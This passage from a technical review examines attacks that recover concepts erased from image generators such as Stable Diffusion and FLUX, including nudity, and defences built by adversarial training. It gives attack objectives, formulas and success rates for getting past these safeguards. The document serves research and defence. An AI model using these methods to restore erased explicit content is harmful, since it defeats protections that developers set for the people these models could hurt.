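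Concept Inversion is harder to stop. On an ESD model with nudity erased, removing 100 directions lowered the attack's success rate only from 85.1% to 75.7%. Removing more directions lowered it to 8.9%, but the quality of ordinary images drops more sharply beyond about 100. These results also require the defender to remove the directions from the attacker's own token. An operator that accepts uploaded tokens could do this, but an attacker who has the weights can skip it. SubDefense cannot block noise added to the prompt encoding, because that noise enters after the vocabulary lookup.

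If the erased concept depended on a few token directions, removing 100 of them should have weakened Concept Inversion much more. Either the model can produce the concept in many ways, or the search can build it from whatever directions remain. In either case, SubDefense cannot remove the concept from the denoiser, because it doesn't change the denoiser's weights.

### Attacks that do not use text

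In March 2026, Qianlong Xiang and colleagues published TINA ("text-free inversion attack"), which tried to test the denoiser directly, without looking for a prompt or a token. It leaves the prompt empty and searches for starting noise from which the erased model generates the concept.

TINA relies on DDIM, a sampler that can run without adding any randomness, so that the starting noise fully determines the picture. It takes a picture of the erased concept, made with the original model, and works backwards one step at a time. Write $z_0$ for the picture's latent and $z_t$ for the latent with $t$ steps' worth of noise. Each backward step has to satisfy

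$$z_t = a_t z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing),$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are known constants. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides. The usual shortcut is to put $z_{t-1}$ into the noise estimate instead, but the errors build up over 50 steps. TINA starts from the shortcut's answer and adjusts $z_t$ up to 25 times to bring the two sides into agreement. The erased model then runs forwards from the resulting noise, still with an empty prompt.

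For tench, TINA succeeded in 68% to 78% of attempts against each of the five erasure methods that Xiang and colleagues tested. Concept Inversion's success rate on the same models ranged from 0% on ScissorHands to 58% on SalUn. For Van Gogh's style, TINA succeeded in 70% of attempts against both ESD and AdvUnlearn and 44% against STEREO. Xiang and colleagues conclude that current methods only hide concepts and leave the visual knowledge in the model.

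TINA's starting noise can encode the whole target image, so its success does not show that the concept was left in the model. The noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the image's latent. With small enough steps, DDIM follows a differential equation that can also be solved in reverse, provided that the network is reasonably smooth. Almost any image then has some starting noise that DDIM will turn back into that image, whether or not the model ever learned what it shows. TINA's success may mean only that it solved the equation accurately.

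The results fit this interpretation. TINA works about equally well on objects whichever method erased them, including on models where learned tokens hardly work. Its success rate on an ESD model also rises from 46% to 70% with more adjustments per step, as we would expect if success depended on accuracy.

Xiang and colleagues support their view with two observations. In a two-dimensional map, the starting noises for four concepts separated little, much as random noise would, but the denoiser's internal activations formed a separate cluster for each concept. However, each starting noise contains 16,384 numbers, so a two-dimensional map is a weak test of whether it is random, and the activations could also separate because the noises encode different pictures. The lower result for Van Gogh on STEREO may be more informative. The reconstructed pictures kept their composition but lost the brushwork,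 possibly because STEREO had damaged the model's knowledge of the style, or because the inversion was less accurate in that case.

When the team tested TINA on PixArt, a newer type of image generator, they found that PixArt could not draw a tench, so they used a parachute instead. They could have inverted pictures of tench anyway, as a control, to test whether TINA can "recover" a concept that a model never had.

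Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, supply much less information about each picture. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They train the autoencoders only on the original model, then compare prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog". They find features that respond to cats in the original model and respond less after erasure.

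The probe selects ten such features at each of three places in the denoiser. During generation, it changes the activation $h$ at each place to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,u,$$

where $u$ is a fixed direction computed from the original model's response to cats, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction is the same for every prompt and every starting noise, so it cannot contain a particular picture. The pose, the lighting and the position of the cat have to come from the erased model.

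Shi and colleagues paired six erasure methods with 13 concepts and had enough usable images to test 67 of the 78 pairs. They counted a concept as recovered if the probe beat randomly chosen features by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. The probe recovered the concept in 40 pairs. These were 26 of the 28 pairs involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos. On a UCE model with cats erased, the detector found a cat in 76% of images made with the probe and in none made with random features. For Van Gogh on UCE, the figures were 15% and 0%.

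These totals are probably optimistic, because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the places in the denoiser and counted the better result for each pair on the same test images. They describe this part as exploratory. When they fixed the settings in advance and made new images for cats and UCE, the detector found a cat in seven of 48 images, against none for random features, which fell short of their own 20-point threshold. In a separate sample, human raters accepted ten of 20 images as showing both the cat and the requested scene, against one of 20 for random features. Some of the images the detector counted as successes showed cat fur but no cat.

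The direction $u$ also comes from a model that has learned the concept of cats. Shi and colleagues found that $u$ can produce the concept even when the prompt does not mention it. They leave open whether the erased model kept the concept or built it from information in $u$.

Five of the six erasure methods changed only the cross-attention layers, so every other layer of the denoiser is identical to the original. Whatever those layers contribute to drawing a cat must still be there. ESD-u instead changes the other layers and leaves cross-attention intact. The probe recovered cats in only 10% of images from that model, compared with 74% for ESD-x, and Lu and colleagues found a similar gap with learned tokens. There was no such gap for bicycles, which the probe restored in every image for both variants, though it often degraded the rest of the scene.

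For edits limited to cross-attention, then, it is much more likely that the attacks find a concept the model kept than that they teach it a new one. AdvUnlearn is an even clearer case because it leaves the entire denoiser unchanged. The question remains open for methods such as STEREO and gradient ascent. A failed search cannot prove that a concept is gone, and TINA's successes cannot prove that it is still there. (A relearning attack, which changes the weights themselves, is even harder to interpret, since it can certainly teach a model something new.)

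### Reading the erased concept from the weights

In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (October 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues try to work out which concepts a developer erased from a model by comparing it with the public model the developer started from. Their method, TRACER, generates no pictures. It needs both models' weights and a list of candidate words, but no information about the erasure method.

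In its simplest form, the idea is to subtract the old weights of a layer from the new ones to get $\Delta W$, then score each candidate word by how strongly the edit affects it:

$$s(c) = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\,c\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2}.$$

Here $c$ is the word's vector, scaled to length 1, and the denominator is the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta W$. TRACER also rebalances strong and weak edits, reduces the influence of features that many words share, and combines the evidence from different layers. It picks the word that explains most of the edit, then looks for another that explains what is left, and stops when confidence drops sharply. Deng and colleagues report that the method takes seconds and identifies erased concepts more accurately than comparing images from the two models.

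If the erased words stand out in this way, the edits must change the model's response to those words more than its response to most others. The formula for UCE shows that an input filter would leave such a trace, but an edit that destroyed the concept could also leave a strong trace along the direction of its name. TRACER therefore does not show whether the model can still draw the concept.

TRACER matters more for keeping secret which concepts a developer erased. Attacks with learned tokens assume that the attacker already knows which concept to look for, and TRACER can identify it. The attacker must have the original model, which can usually draw the erased concept anyway, so what the attacker learns is which concept the developer chose to erase. Deng and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes a few people's likenesses to protect their privacy, where the list of names may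 itself be sensitive.

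## Do the attacks work on models with newer text encoders?

Almost all the erased models discussed so far were made from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Newer open models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the FLUX.1 models that Black Forest Labs released in 2024, use different text encoders and a different kind of denoiser. The effect of a learned token or an altered encoding depends on both components, so results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not apply to newer models.

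### What changed after Stable Diffusion 1.4

According to *TEA* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3.5 encodes text with T5-XXL, a large language model from Google, and two versions of CLIP. FLUX.1-dev uses the same T5 and one CLIP encoder. Unlike CLIP, T5 was trained only on text. In FLUX, T5 supplies the prompt encoding, and CLIP supplies only a pooled vector for the whole prompt.

This gives an attacker many more numbers to adjust. A T5 encoding can have 256 positions of 4,096 numbers each, or about 1.05 million in all, nearly 18 times as many as in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A learned token for T5 has 4,096 numbers, so a token made for the older model doesn't fit. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the attacker would need a vector for each encoder's lookup table to control the new token fully. The pooled CLIP vector in FLUX has far fewer numbers, but *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025)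 reports, without giving figures, that optimising CLIP embeddings barely affects FLUX's images.

The denoiser is now a transformer instead of a U-Net. FLUX's has 12 billion weights, according to *EraseAnything++* (2026), about 14 times as many as the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It has no separate cross-attention layers. Each attention layer joins the text positions and the image patches into one sequence and computes

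$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad Q = [Q_{\text{text}};\,Q_{\text{image}}], \quad K = [K_{\text{text}};\,K_{\text{image}}].$$

The part of $A$ that links image queries to text keys acts as cross-attention. But the text positions also have queries, so they collect information from the image and from each other, and their vectors change from block to block. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same encoding $c$, whereas FLUX takes in the encoding once and then processes it together with the image through 57 blocks. An attacker who adds noise to the encoding in FLUX therefore has less direct control over what the later layers receive. The attacker can still compute the gradient with respect to the encoding, but each step of the search takes more computation.

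FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 also predict a velocity instead of the noise. During training, the program mixes a latent $z$ and noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, and the denoiser estimates the direction from one to the other:

$$z_s = (1-s)\,z + s\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{target} = \epsilon - z.$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 (a clean latent) to 1 (pure noise). Writing $u_\theta$ for the denoiser's estimate, the learned-token search becomes

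$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{z,s,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert (\epsilon - z) - u_\theta(z_s, s, c(v))\rVert_2^2\,\right].$$

This change should make little difference to an attacker. Because $\epsilon = z_s + (1-s)(\epsilon - z)$, an attacker can convert any velocity estimate into a noise estimate, and the error in the noise is $(1-s)$ times the error in the velocity. The two losses therefore differ only in how much weight they give to each noise level.

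Researchers have disagreed even about whether erasure methods work on newer models. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the erasure method ESD on FLUX, using training code from ESD's developers that already supports FLUX. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) left ESD out of its FLUX experiments, on the grounds that ESD works on predicted noise and is therefore incompatible with FLUX, which predicts velocities.

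### Does T5 resist shifts in meaning?

Jiang and colleagues argue that attacks designed for Stable Diffusion often fail on FLUX because T5's vectors capture the meaning of whole sentences, while CLIP's capture the meaning of words. They computed a concept vector for nudity as Ring-A-Bell does, using 50 pairs of prompts published by its developers, and looked for the vocabulary words closest to that vector. In CLIP, the five closest words all described states of undress. In T5, they were "matter", "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline". Jiang and colleagues conclude that Ring-A-Bell cannot transfer directly to FLUX.

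The word lists suggest that a direction in T5's space is hard to translate into a word, but an attacker who adds noise to the encoding doesn't need a word. The team could have tested whether T5 resists that kind of attack by adding the concept vector to a T5 encoding and looking at what FLUX drew, but they report no such test. They also tried only one concept.

Another of their observations fits poorly with the idea that T5 stores only sentence-level meaning. When they shuffled the words of "A red car driving on a beautiful mountain highway", FLUX still drew a red car, mountains and a highway. They take this as support for their view, but the shuffled prompt was no longer a sentence, so the result seems to show that the words were enough.

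Their attention maps also indicate that the position of a single word still has its own effect on the image, even though T5 has mixed information between positions. In the original FLUX, the matching part of the image attends to the position of the word "soccer". After erasure, this attention largely disappears.

Jiang and colleagues also use the maps to argue that all existing erasure methods for FLUX work by suppressing attention to the concept's words. If they are right, erasure on FLUX is as narrow as it often was on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a learned token elsewhere in T5's space might escape it. However, the team adapted ESD and Ablating Concepts to train only FLUX's queries and keys, because training the values had proved unstable. Queries and keys determine only the attention weights, so a method that trains only these has to work by changing attention. At least these two methods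 may therefore suppress attention because of how the team adapted them.

### Older attacks on erased FLUX models

The team's attack, ReFlux, retrains a small set of FLUX's attention weights so that the erased concept's words influence the image again. They compared it with older prompt attacks on erased versions of FLUX.1-dev. The table gives success rates in percent for their harmless concepts. For Van Gogh, an image counts as a success if a classifier ranks his style among its three most likely answers. The objects are everyday things such as cars and towers. The "Ring-A-Bell" results are for an enhanced version of that attack. EraseAnything is an erasure method designed for FLUX.

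| Concept | Erasure method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReFlux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | Ablating Concepts | 12.0 | 18.0 | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| Van Gogh | ESD | 2.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| Van Gogh | EraseAnything | 2.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 28.0 |
| Objects | Ablating Concepts | 49.3 | 68.3 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Objects | EraseAnything | 25.4 | 56.8 | 92.8 | 95.3 |

UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches only for text, did nearly as well as an attack that changes the weights. For nudity, it succeeded in 64% to 98% of cases, depending on the erasure method. These results are hard to reconcile with the team's statement that existing attacks "perform poorly on Flux".

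Their explanation is that UnlearnDiffAtk often produces distorted images on FLUX, which the nudity detector flags anyway. Some evidence supports this. They describe grid patterns and collapsed shapes in the images, and 20 human raters and GPT-5 both rated ReFlux's image quality higher. But they did not count UnlearnDiffAtk's successes again without the distorted images, so it is unknown how much those images affected the results.

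### Retraining the weights

In September 2026, Tae and colleagues compared attacks on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 1.4, using six erasure methods on each model. Their relearning attack, Concept Score Relearning (CSR), trains the erased model to reproduce an exaggerated version of how the original model's prediction changes when a prompt names the concept. This is roughly ESD in reverse, and the same objective works whether the model predicts noise or velocity.

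For nudity, a strict count of successes includes only detections of explicit nudity, and a broad count adds exposed bellies, armpits, feet and male chests. The table gives the percentage of images that counted as successes, averaged over the six erasure methods.

| Attack | FLUX, strict | SD 1.4, strict | FLUX, broad | SD 1.4, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 8.6 | 23.7 | 18.8 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 15.9 | 6.1 | 22.1 | 31.7 |
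| P4D | 12.9 | 5.8 | 19.5 | 34.4 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 20.4 | 13.0 | 30.0 | 43.0 |
| ReFlux | 11.4 | 12.9 | 27.8 | 30.3 |
| CSR | 50.5 | 40.3 | 68.0 | 54.9 |

CSR raised the average strict rate from 7.60% to 50.47% on FLUX and from 8.60% to 40.29% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The three prompt attacks gave mixed results and sometimes lowered the rate. For example, both UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D reduced it from 10.53% to zero for Ablating Concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

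Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks harder to attack with prompts than FLUX by the strict count, but easier by the broad count. By the strict count, prompt attacks lowered the rate in two of 18 comparisons on FLUX and in 11 of 18 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. By the broad count, they lowered it in ten of 18 on FLUX and in two of 18 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Nudity may also be an unusually difficult test. When Tae and colleagues tried the same three attacks on FLUX models with Van Gogh's or Picasso's style erased, none lowered the rate. When EraseAnything was used to erase Picasso's style, ordinary prompts succeeded in 12% of cases, P4D in 50%, Ring-A-Bell in 60% and UnlearnDiffAtk in 68%.

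CSR achieves its larger gains under a different threat model. The attacker needs the erased model's weights, the ability to retrain them, and the original model, which can already generate the concept. Nobody could carry out this attack by typing a prompt or uploading a learned token to a service. But the attack shows that a developer who publishes an erased model cannot count on the concept staying erased.

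CSR also raised the strict rate above that of the model before erasure. It reached 50.47%, compared with 19.65% for the original FLUX.1-dev on the same prompts, because CSR's training target exaggerates the original model's response.

### Harder targets or poorly adapted attacks?

Prompt attacks have produced weak results on FLUX, possibly because FLUX is harder to attack through its text input or because researchers have not adapted the attacks well.

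The broad count somewhat supports the view that FLUX is harder to attack. On that count, all three prompt attacks raised the average on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only Ring-A-Bell did so on FLUX. Searching also takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues report more than 20 minutes per prompt on FLUX, and Tae and colleagues report up to about 52 minutes per prompt across their tests. Part of this computation goes into choosing among tens of thousands of vocabulary entries, which a continuous attack doesn't have to do.

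Different teams also get very different results from the same attack on FLUX, which is further evidence of poor adaptation. Against EraseAnything with nudity erased, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 82.57% of cases in Jiang and colleagues' tests but only 26.67% in Tae and colleagues' broad count. ReFlux, which was designed for FLUX, succeeded in at least 72% of cases in every nudity test its developers ran, but it averaged 27.8% in Tae and colleagues' broad count. FLUX's architecture cannot explain these gaps, so they must come from differences in the implementation, the prompts, the scoring or the strength of the erasure.

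Tae and colleagues' results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are also suspiciously low. UnlearnDiffAtk's developers reached about 76% on an ESD model with nudity erased. Tae and colleagues used the developers' code but reached only 3.51% on an ESD model by the strict count and 16.84% by the broad one. If the attack does this badly on the kind of model it was made for, we can't infer much about FLUX from a low score there.

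For FLUX, the team rebuilt UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D to search for T5 tokens and match the velocity, but they describe no further tuning. When they moved ReFlux to Stable Diffusion 1.4, they had to switch off two parts of its objective that made the attack unstable. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D may have needed similar adjustments on FLUX.

They used Ring-A-Bell without adapting it, searching for its prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4's CLIP encoder and giving the resulting text to FLUX. It still had the highest average of the three prompt attacks on FLUX, by both counts. It also succeeded in 48.10% of cases on a FLUX model protected by *TEA*, a defence that retrains the text encoders. Text found through CLIP can therefore still work after T5 has processed it, whatever T5's nearest words look like.

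Better erasure can also make an attack look weak. On FLUX.1 Schnell, a faster version of the model, *FlowErase-RL* measured how much of the original model's nudity remained under each attack. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, 87.14% remained with EraseAnything, 71.31% with ESD and 4.91% with the paper's own method. All three erased models have the same text encoders, so the difference comes from the erasure.

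None of these studies tests a learned token or encoding noise designed for T5. The closest is the FLUX version of P4D, which would be a learned-token attack if it did not round to vocabulary entries. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found single vectors that override a prompt on models including DeepFloyd, which uses T5 as its text encoder. Those vectors removed objects from an ordinary model's images rather than recovering an erased concept, but they suggest that T5 alone does not stop an optimised vector from controlling the picture.

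Typed prompts can recover Picasso's style from erased FLUX models. An attacker who adds noise to the whole encoding could reproduce the encodings of those prompts if they can set both the T5 encoding and the pooled CLIP vector, so working inputs exist for this attack too. It is still unknown how easily a continuous search would find them. A fair test would first check that the search can learn a harmless object, such as a particular church, on the original FLUX, and then run it on an erased model.

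## How well does training against embedding attacks protect a model?

Erasure methods such as ESD train a model to suppress a concept when a prompt names it, but attackers can still produce the concept with other inputs. *Adversarial training* searches for an input that brings the concept back, updates the weights so that this input stops working, and then attacks the updated model. Developers already used this approach to make image classifiers resist small changes to a picture.

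### Two nested problems

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, wrote this down as one optimisation problem inside another. Their method is AdvUnlearn, and most of the team had also worked on the attack UnlearnDiffAtk. An inner search finds the prompt that best restores the concept, and an outer update removes the concept under that prompt while preserving other images:

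$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{erase}}(\theta, p_*) + \gamma\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) \qquad\text{where}\qquad p_* = \arg\min_{p'} L_{\text{attack}}(\theta, p').$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights in training, and $p_*$ is the prompt from the inner search, which may contain learned vectors. The erasure loss is ESD's loss, computed for $p_*$ instead of the concept's name. The other two losses are

$$L_{\text{attack}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,p') - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,p)\rVert_2^2, \qquad L_{\text{keep}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,r) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,r)\rVert_2^2,$$

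where $p$ is the concept's name, $r$ is an ordinary prompt, $\theta_0$ marks the frozen original weights and $\gamma$ sets how much preservation counts. The attack loss is the same as P4D's.

For a developer who wants to erase churches, one round goes like this:

1. The program puts an extra token in front of "church" and gives it a random vector.
2. It adjusts the vector in 30 small steps, bringing the current model's noise estimates closer to the original model's estimates for "church".
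3. It picks five ordinary prompts from a list of 243, all of the form "a photo of" some object.
4. It updates the weights once. The update suppresses churches under the prompt from step 2 and keeps the noise estimates for the five ordinary prompts close to the original model's.

Each of the 1,000 training rounds starts from a new random vector. A round takes about 79 seconds on one workstation graphics card, so the full run takes nearly 22 hours. A faster version uses one attack step instead of 30 and takes about 12 seconds per round, but it protects less well. After the team erased nudity from the model, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 28.87% of cases against the fast version and 21.13% against the full one.

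The preservation term weakens the erasure. Increasing $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 raised the attack's success rate on nudity from 13.18% to 36.63%. The team also had a language model remove prompts related to the concept from the ordinary prompts. Without this filter, the success rate was 38.03% instead of 21.13%, presumably because the training was then preserving part of what it was supposed to erase.

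The earlier two-number toy model, in which the attacker used a leftover second weight, shows why the terms conflict. An inner search would find the same attack, and the outer update would lower that weight. But if pictures of towers also depend on that weight, the preservation term pushes it back up. A real model may also have many such leftover weights, and each round lowers only the ones that the search used.

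### The first defences

Receler, from 2023, was an early use of this approach. It trains the components that it adds to the denoiser against learned prompts. In 2024, Kim and colleagues followed with RACE, which needs no added components. Its inner search is the single-step attack with noise on the prompt encoding, and its outer loss is

$$L_{\text{RACE}} = \big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c+d) - \big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)]\big)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

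RACE adds the noise $d$ only to the encoding given to the model being trained. The target still comes from the plain encoding $c$, so RACE trains the denoiser to give the same suppressed output for every encoding near the concept's name. Substituting the perturbed encoding directly into ESD's loss instead gave worse erasure and worse image quality.

RACE has no preservation term. Kim and colleagues added a penalty for moving the weights away from the original model's, which removed nearly half of RACE's protection relative to ESD. On nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 80% of cases against ESD, 47% against RACE and 62% against RACE with the penalty.

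The table compares the success rates of UnlearnDiffAtk, in percent, before and after adversarial training. Each defence has its own ESD baseline because the two teams ran separate tests.

| Concept | ESD | RACE | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 36 | 4 | 36 | 2 |
| Church | 68 | 38 | 60 | 6 |
| Parachute | 60 | 38 | 58 | 14 |
| Golf ball | 16 | 6 | – | – |
| Garbage truck | – | – | 26 | 8 |
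| Tench | – | – | 48 | 4 |
| Nudity | 80 | 47 | 73 | 21 |

Both defences helped with every concept. RACE nearly stopped the attack on Van Gogh's style, but more than a third of the attacks on churches and parachutes still succeeded against it.

RACE did much less for two broader concepts, lowering the attack's success rate from 79% to 68% for violence and from 85% to 80% for illegal acts. Kim and colleagues suspect that the words "violence" and "illegal act" describe the unwanted pictures badly. They found that the CLIP score for the match between word and pictures was 0.658 for nudity but only 0.533 for violence and 0.526 for illegal acts. If they are right, searching near a concept's name does not help much when the name describes the concept poorly.

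STEREO, also from 2024, runs the full learned-token attack during training. It learns a token that restores the concept, erases that token, learns another on the resulting model, and repeats this several times. It then goes back to the original model and erases all the tokens at once.

### Using inverted tokens to set the size of an edit

The team behind Concept Inversion used learned tokens for a more limited purpose. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, wanted an edit that does not depend on any prompt. In their Task Vector edit, $\theta_{\text{concept}}$ marks a copy of the denoiser that they trained on 30 pictures of the concept with an empty caption:

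$$\theta = \theta_0 - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{concept}} - \theta_0).$$

Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult because a small value leaves the concept in place and a large one damages everything else. To choose it, the team learned 100 tokens that all made the original model draw the concept. They forced the tokens to differ from each other and to lie at various distances from the concept's name. They then tried edits of different sizes, made one picture per token, and scored each edit by the highest CLIP similarity between any of its pictures and the concept's name.

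With fewer than five tokens, this score made a value of $\alpha$ look safe even though Concept Inversion could still defeat an edit at that value. Using more tokens led to a larger and more robust edit. However, the tokens come from the original model, and a real attacker would search the edited one. Pham and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on such tokens often working on both models.

They also tested the idea on a model small enough to search almost exhaustively, which drew handwritten digits from a prompt of eight numbers. They erased zeros in two ways, by ordinary retraining and by the task-vector edit. The retraining taught the model to draw other digits when asked for a zero. With five possible values for each number, there are $5^8 = 390{,}625$ prompts, and some of them still produced a zero with very high probability after retraining. After the task-vector edit, none of the prompts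 they tried produced a zero with nearly as high a probability.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the task-vector edit reduced Concept Inversion's average accuracy on ten objects to 0.2%, compared with about 60% on ESD and UCE models. However, typing an object's name still produced the object in 10.8% of pictures from the task-vector models. For French horn, typing the name worked in 26.1% of pictures, while the attack's learned token worked in none.

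The attack should have done at least as well as the name alone, because "church" is a single token and the search could have chosen its vector, which would have given 12.4% instead of 0.4%. Since the search missed an input known to work, 0.2% is not an upper limit on what one token can recover. The search probably missed it because the edit makes the denoiser worse at predicting noise in pictures of the concept, and that prediction error guides the search. Lu and colleagues still found task vectors fairly robust in tests that also included other kinds of attack.

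### Text encoder or U-Net?

AdvUnlearn differs from the other early defences in what it trains. Zhang and colleagues began with the U-Net, as ESD does, and switched to the text encoder after the results for nudity:

| Method | Part trained | UnlearnDiffAtk success (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training only | U-Net | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79 | 19.88 |
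| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |

Adversarial training of the U-Net without the preservation term damaged ordinary images. Adding the term repaired the damage but removed most of the protection. Applying the full method to the text encoder instead gave much better protection and slightly better images. The text encoder also has far fewer weights to train.

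It is unclear from the table how much the attacks contributed to this result. Plain ESD in the text encoder was the most robust, at 3.52%, without any attacks in its training. It ruined ordinary images, but the preservation term alone might have fixed that. The team did not report a version with the preservation term and no inner search, so this remains untested. The search seems to help somewhat, since training with 30 attack steps protected better than training with one.

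Training only the encoder's first layer gave satisfactory results for objects and styles, but for nudity, protection kept improving as the team trained more layers.

Another argument for training the text encoder is that other models can use it. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder with Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove nudity, then put it into three other models without further training. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 95.74% to 16.20% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 83.10% to 42.96% on Protogen and from 90.14% to 61.27% on DreamShaper. It fell less on the last two, which are customised models that differ more from version 1.4. The encoder had learned to produce encodings that version 1.4's denoiser does not turn into nudity, and another denoiser may respond to them differently.

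Training the encoder offers little protection when a model's weights are published, because an attacker can put the original encoder back or add noise to the encoder's output. The defence makes more sense for a service that accepts only typed text.

### How much of the concept does the search cover?

Most of the newer work starts from the suspicion that the inner searches find too little of the concept. Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) tested this in *SuMa* by erasing learned tokens one at a time. They learned a token for a concept on the ordinary model and saved many versions of its vector along the way. When they erased one version with Ablating Concepts, the others, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to it, stopped working too. They then repeated the search on the erased model and recovered the concept with a new vector, whose similarity to the old ones was only 0.3 to 0.4.

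They concluded that a concept occupies a *subspace*, meaning all the combinations of several vectors, and that erasure spreads to tokens whose similarity to the erased subspace is above about 0.6. Repeating the cycle of learning and erasing supported this, because tokens learned after the first three had an average similarity above 0.6 to the subspace that those three span. A random vector of 768 numbers would have a similarity of only about 0.06 to such a subspace, so the added dimensions alone don't explain the result. When they used STEREO's final stage to erase two tokens together, a learned-token attack still succeeded in 85.32% of cases, compared with 3.21% when they erased three.

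STEREO pushes the concept's tokens away from the concept without giving them a destination, and Nguyen and colleagues blame this for the damage it does to ordinary images. SuMa, their own method, gives each token a nearby destination. While it learns a token $u_j$ for, say, garbage trucks, it also saves an early version $v_j$ from step 50 of the 500-step search. At that stage the vector tends to produce something more general, such as an ordinary truck. After several rounds, SuMa has a set of target tokens and a set of reference tokens. It then trains the key and value matrices $W_i$ in cross-attention to minimise

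$$L_{\text{proj}} = \sum_{i,j}\big\lVert W_i\,\mathcal{T}(u_j) - P_i W_i\,\mathcal{T}(u_j)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(u_j)$ is the encoding of a short prompt with the target token, and $P_i$ projects onto the subspace that the reference tokens span in layer $i$. The loss is zero when the denoiser can represent the garbage truck entirely as a combination of those more general concepts. A matching term keeps the reference tokens unchanged.

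With this loss alone, an attacker could still learn a token that produced the concept on the edited model, but that token did not work on the original. The edit had apparently moved the concept to a different embedding, which Pham and colleagues had suspected earlier erasure methods of doing. Adding the loss from Ablating Concepts, which changes the model's noise estimates directly, solved most of the problem.

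SuMa's results depend on choosing the destination carefully. For objects, a learned token recovered the concept in 12% of cases when SuMa used the vectors from step 50, but in 56% when it used those from step 70, which were already too close to the target. SuMa also works less well for nudity than for narrow concepts such as a particular cartoon character. Building the subspaces takes a long time.

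PARSE (Saha et al., July 2026) also enlarges the subspace it erases, but without training the model. In the paper's own tests, learned tokens succeeded even less often against PARSE than against STEREO. If that result holds up, finding enough of the concept to erase matters at least as much as how the weights are then changed.

### Better searches with less computing

STEREO and SuMa cover more of the concept by running the full learned-token search several times. Yin and colleagues instead tried to make a short search more effective. They attribute the weakness of earlier defences to searches that sample too few denoising steps and noise patterns. RACE uses one denoising step and noise pattern for the whole search, while AdvUnlearn draws a new pair at each search step.

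Their method, S-GRACE, keeps the single sample and adds guidance from the original text encoder $\mathcal{T}$. It searches for a token embedding $v$ that minimises

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,v)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\big(1 - \text{sim}(\mathcal{T}(v_{\text{name}}), \mathcal{T}(v))\big),$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $v_{\text{name}}$ is the embedding of the concept's name. The second term rewards vectors that the encoder treats as similar in meaning to the name.

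For Van Gogh, the guidance raised the CLIP score between the resulting pictures and the concept from 24.77 to 26.69, close to the 27.24 from a search with ten samples. For church, it raised the score only slightly, from 23.95 to 24.08. There is therefore stronger evidence that short searches miss part of a concept than that this guidance fixes the problem.

The guidance might also misdirect the search. Pham and colleagues found that an ESD model still produced images in Van Gogh's style when the input was far from his name. A search that favours inputs close to the name could miss those inputs. But S-GRACE measures closeness after the encoder's layers, and two tokens that are far apart before those layers may still have similar encodings, so this weakness is possible but undemonstrated.

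In the outer update, S-GRACE trains the text encoder. One loss term pushes the new encoding of $v$ away from the original encoding of the concept's name, and another keeps it close to the original encoding of $v$. These terms conflict because the search chose $v$ to resemble the concept. The compromise is meant to be something similar but harmless, which should disturb other images less than an arbitrary replacement would. A third term keeps the encodings of related prompts unchanged. Yin and colleagues report that erasing a concept takes four minutes and that S-GRACE is more robust than earlier methods. Because it leaves the denoiser unchanged, S-GRACE is, like AdvUnlearn, still vulnerable to an attacker who can set the prompt encoding directly.

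### Choosing what to steer away from

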